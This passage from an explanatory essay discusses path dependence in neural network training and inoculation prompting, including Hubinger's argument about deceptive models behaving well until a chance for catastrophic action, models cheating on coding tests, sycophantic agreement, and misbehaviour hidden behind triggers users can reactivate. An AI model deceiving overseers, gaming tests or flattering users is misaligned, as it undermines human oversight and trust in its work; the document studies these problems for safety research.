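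Late repairs are also more likely to work if the cause is starvation. If the network has learned the desired feature but does not use it, developers may be able to make the network use it by retraining the last layer. Shrinking the weights restores some of the error signal, but the network may still not learn the right feature. Neither repair would reliably move a network out of a stable state that depends on its lower layers.

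### Differences between developers and the choice of a prior

High path dependence would make it harder to copy a safe training procedure. Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that small changes could affect a model's alignment more than its capabilities, so a second developer might reproduce a safe model's capabilities without its safety. The danger is smaller if alignment and capabilities are closely linked, because a faulty copy would then also perform badly. The experiments with repeated language-model runs suggest that models with similar test scores can still differ.

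Training runs near a boundary between stable states may diverge after trivial changes, so developers would need to test several separately trained copies of a model. Gradient starvation, by contrast, can make every developer's model fail in the same way, as when all ten networks in the Coloured MNIST experiment relied on colour. Agreement between different laboratories' models would then be no evidence that they had learned the right feature.

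Path dependence also affects whether developers can build a chosen prior into training, meaning a fixed preference among solutions, such as one for small circuits or short computations. If Hubinger's second argument is right, developers might want a prior that disfavours deception. Hebbar and Hubinger warn that training may be unable to reach the preferred solution, or that other features may take the gradient that solution needs.

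A ridge between stable states creates this problem, because training can lose a solution that the prior favours if that solution starts too small. Gradient starvation alone need not create it, since in the linearised regime the solution that the prior favours can itself be one in which a feature is starved. The prior then works as specified, and the remedy is to choose a different one, such as the output penalty in spectral decoupling.

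### When a model influences its own training data

A commenter on the 2022 path-dependence post expected the main safety-relevant path dependence to come from reinforcement learning, rather than from stable alternative representations or gradient starvation. A model's behaviour during reinforcement learning affects which situations it encounters and which rewards it receives, so a small early difference in behaviour can change the later training data. Pretraining on a fixed text dataset has no such feedback loop, though the commenter thought that training on a model's own written reasoning could create one.

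Suppose an agent can solve a task in one way that earns 1 point or another that earns 2, and it tries the better way once in 1,000 attempts on average. The chance that it never does so in its first 1,000 attempts is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. In those runs, the agent has no evidence that the better way exists. If training reinforces whatever earns points, the agent may become even less likely to try it. A supervised network keeps seeing the examples that its current solution gets wrong, but this agent may never make the attempt that would reveal the better way.

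This is not path dependence under a strict definition that holds the data fixed, because the two agents learn from different data. But developers of such systems fix the environment and the reward, not the individual experiences, so for them the outcome does depend on the path. Detecting a stable state or a starved feature would not be enough to control that outcome. Developers would also have to control what the agent tries, or show different agents some of the same experiences. Training fresh networks on one agent's recorded attempts could help separate the effect of the data from the effect of the network's internal state.

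The objection is plausible, and it matters because frontier developers use reinforcement learning heavily. In his talk, Hubinger was asked about models that influence their own training, and he thought his argument basically stayed the same. He treats everything before the first opportunity for a catastrophic action as training. That preserves his account of why a deceptive model would behave well, but it does not address how small differences in experience might lead to different goals.

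### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, which two groups published under that name at the same time in 2025, resembles deliberate gradient starvation. Developers can use it when training examples teach a useful skill together with an unwanted trait. They add an instruction asking for the trait to each training prompt, train on the unchanged answers, and leave the instruction out when they use the model.

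Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals.

They also tested the method on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour in three settings, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a similar instruction that mentioned no fault did not have this effect.

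Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested smaller open models in four settings, usually with at least five seeds:

| Unwanted trait in the training data | Instruction during training | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Code written only to pass the visible test | Pass the visible test and fail on other inputs | More correct solutions and less cheating than with ordinary training |
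| Higher ratings for restaurant reviews that mention ambiance | Rate such reviews higher | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Agreement with a user's answer to a mathematics problem | Treat the user's answer as correct | Most instructions reduced agreement with wrong answers |
| Hostile replies to online posts | Write a mean or harassing reply | Four of five instructions reduced harassment |

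In the coding test, two of the four instructions made the model better at writing correct programs than before fine-tuning, even though every training example showed cheating. But the method can be sensitive to wording. In the mathematics test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

### Does starvation explain inoculation?

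Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model generally. This matches the first part of the starvation mechanism. When a language model gives the correct next word a probability of $p$, the residual for that word is $1-p$. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, the residual falls from 0.99 to 0.05, and the training signal for that word becomes about 20 times weaker. But here the error falls because of an instruction that the developers later remove, whereas in gradient starvation it falls because of a feature the model learned earlier.

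Wichers and colleagues put a similar idea into a formula. If training rewards the trait at a level $T^*$, and the model already shows it at a level $T_s$ when given the instruction, the change without the instruction is

$$\Delta T=k\,(T^*-T_s)$$

where $k$ is the fraction of the learned change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose that the rewarded level is 90, the model's ordinary level is 10, and the instruction raises it to 80. With $k=1$, training without the instruction raises the trait by 80 points, while training with it raises the trait by only 10.

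The value of $k$ also helps distinguish two explanations. If the instruction starves the trait of gradient, the trait should change little, whether or not the instruction is present. If the model instead learns to show the trait only when it is given the instruction, the trait should grow when the instruction is present but not otherwise, and $k$ should be close to zero.

In a test with writing styles such as brevity and playfulness, Wichers and colleagues found that $k$ was usually close to 1, as the starvation account requires. The formula also predicts that instructions that bring out the trait more strongly before training should work better. In the four cases where they could test this, they found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait and how well it worked. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish.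 "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although a similar test with a character who used capitals gave a weaker result.

Other results do not fit this explanation. In the coding test, none of the instructions made the original Qwen 2 model cheat, so they should not have reduced the training signal for cheating, but they still protected the model. A worked example of cheating also protected another model without making it cheat before training. In these cases, the models may have learned to connect cheating with the instruction.

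Later studies support this second explanation. *Countdown-Code* (2026) applied the method to reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles. Two models cheated nearly every time with the training instruction and almost never without it. Unless the instruction already produced such high rates before training, the models must have learned to cheat and tied the behaviour to the prompt. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) likewise describes inoculation as moving the triggers for harmful behaviour outside the contexts where people normally use a model.

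If the trait remains behind a trigger, a user may be able to bring it back. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the trigger by adding clean examples under neutral, unrelated and opposite instructions. But when Africa and Holmes tested that method in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), typing the training instruction still made 12 to 32 per cent of answers misaligned in the informative tests. They replaced the instruction with a newly trained token that users cannot type, which reduced the figure to at most 8 per cent. They conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it.

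*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest formal link to gradient starvation. It treats the instruction as "explaining away" the unwanted trait, so that training teaches only the part of the preferred behaviour that the instruction leaves unexplained. However, the derivation concerns the best solution under a given reward, so it doesn't take the order of learning into account.

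Starvation may occur more literally in gradient routing, which sends updates from detected cheating into a separate part of the network and removes that part before use. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) suggests that undetected cheating may then produce smaller updates. If so, the removable part would be acting like the feature learned first in gradient starvation, but the paper cites only suggestive earlier evidence for the effect.

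The original method also has practical limits. Developers must be able to describe the unwanted trait in advance. An instruction can also suppress a useful trait that often accompanies the unwanted one, as when inoculating against playfulness stopped a model from learning empathy. In preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues, protection sometimes weakened with longer training. Both 2025 papers tested only supervised fine-tuning, and Africa and Holmes cite later work in which the method gave only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning. They also report that Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

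The explanation therefore matches part of the starvation mechanism in some settings, but the method as a whole only resembles it. A more direct test would measure the gradients that promote the trait with and without the instruction, then remove the instruction partway through training. If a small residual was the only protection, the model should start to learn the trait as a general behavior as soon as the instruction is removed.
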